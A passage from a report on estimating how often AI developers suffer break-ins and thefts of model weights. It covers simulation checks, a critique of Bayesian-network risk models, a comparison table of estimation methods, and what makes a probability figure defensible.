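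The theft and break-in estimates should also be compatible, since every theft of weights from a developer's own systems involves a break-in. At q = 0.5, the pessimist's estimated theft rate is 44% of the estimated break-in rate. If 44% of break-ins ended in theft, there would be an 18% chance that none of the three known break-ins did, which makes the pessimist's view somewhat implausible but still possible.

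Simulated records can be used to test whether the method recovers a known rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 thefts per developer-year, an annual probability of 4.9%, and the other assumptions are correct. About 70% of simulated four-year records contain no known theft, and from these the middle planner estimates 2.8%. Another 25% contain one known campaign and give an estimate of 8.2%, and the rest give 13% or more. The estimates average 4.7%, close to the true probability, although no single record gives 4.9%.

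Simulation also shows which mistakes would go unnoticed. If the true q is 0.1 but the analyst assumes 0.5, 93% of the simulated records contain no known intrusions. In those cases the analyst would report 2.8% and have no reason to suspect that the assumed q is wrong.

A hindsight test uses real records from an industry with better data. The analyst picks firms with four years of history, applies the model using only what was public by the end of year four, and checks the forecasts against year five. Among 1,000 firms with a forecast of 3%, about 30 should have an incident. If 60 do, the model's forecasts are too low. Using today's version of the database for the first four years would spoil the test, because that version includes incidents disclosed later.

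Sangari and Dallal tested their delay correction in a similar way, and its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Such a test could show whether the formulas work for ordinary breaches, but it can't check the prior for theft of weights or the chance of catching a foreign intelligence service.

#### A warning from industrial control systems

Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel (2025), in *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective*, used simulation to test Bayesian networks, a more complicated kind of model. These networks link the steps of an attack in a graph and give each step a table of probabilities that depend on earlier steps. Even their example, an attack on a tiny industrial network, needed more than 20 nodes.

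Researchers added random noise to the tables of a few nodes at a time and ran 1,000 simulations for each method of choosing nodes. The errors in the results varied widely, even with what they considered a small amount of noise. They concluded that these models are unsuitable for managing cyber risk in industrial systems until companies have much more clean data.

Their formula for how much data is enough supports the warning. For 20 nodes with at most two direct causes each, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1 per node, it requires at most about 8 million clean records. They acknowledge that far fewer are often enough for familiar attacks, where experts can fill the gaps.

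The noise may not have been small, though. Its standard deviation was 1, which is very large for a probability unless the noise was scaled down. The paper also tried noise from a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and described its mean as finite, when it is infinite.

The result applies only partly to the model here, which estimates one rate instead of dozens of linked probabilities. Lemiesa and colleagues estimated their networks' probability tables by maximum likelihood, without priors. With no known thefts, that method would give a rate of zero. Their warning applies more directly to anyone who breaks a theft into many steps and guesses a probability for each.

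### What each method can deliver

| Method | What it needs | What it delivers for AI developers now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of three | A clean record and its exposure | An upper bound, but no estimate |
| Gamma prior | An opinion formed without the record | An estimate that mostly reflects the prior |
| Partial pooling | Similar events at similar firms | A useful rate of break-ins, but not of thefts |
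| Models of clustering | Dozens of events, linked to campaigns | Only the results of assumed values of M |
| Delay correction | Years in which reporting is complete | A small and fairly reliable adjustment |
| Detection models | Tests or audits that reveal missed intrusions | A range of scenarios |
| Survival models | Twenty or more first compromises | Nothing beyond the Poisson model |
| Loss curves | Losses from similar events | Nothing for stolen weights |
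| Expert elicitation | Experts with a tested record | A prior, but little proof of its accuracy |
| Evidence synthesis | Sources with different biases | A combined estimate that depends on assumed biases |

The methods that need the least data are the most useful here. Penetration tests that measure q, the probability of detection, would probably be the best investment, because detection matters most for break-ins and developers can run them without waiting for a real attack.

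### What makes a figure defensible

To be defensible, an annual probability needs a written definition of what counts as a break-in, a stated exposure and a list of assumptions that a critic can change. It should also be a range, because scarce data make models of AI risk hard to validate, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges.

The hardest requirement is that the conclusion must hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. The middle estimate of 2.8% for theft fails this requirement because a different prior can cut it by two-thirds or nearly quadruple it. In every cell of the main table, however, a developer's annual probability of theft is below 25% and its annual probability of a hostile break-in is above 10%. Both of these broader conclusions would need revising if somebody confirmed several thefts or showed that the three known break-ins were a fluke.

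Much stricter claims cannot be defended. The same paper cites a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. By the rule of three, six AI developers would need about 57,000 years without a theft to show a rate that low.

A regulator could not enforce even a limit of 1% a year using the current record, because the optimist's estimate is just under it and the middle planner's is almost three times as high. The regulator could more easily enforce a limit on the share of test intrusions that a developer fails to notice, since a few dozen tests would give a usable estimate.
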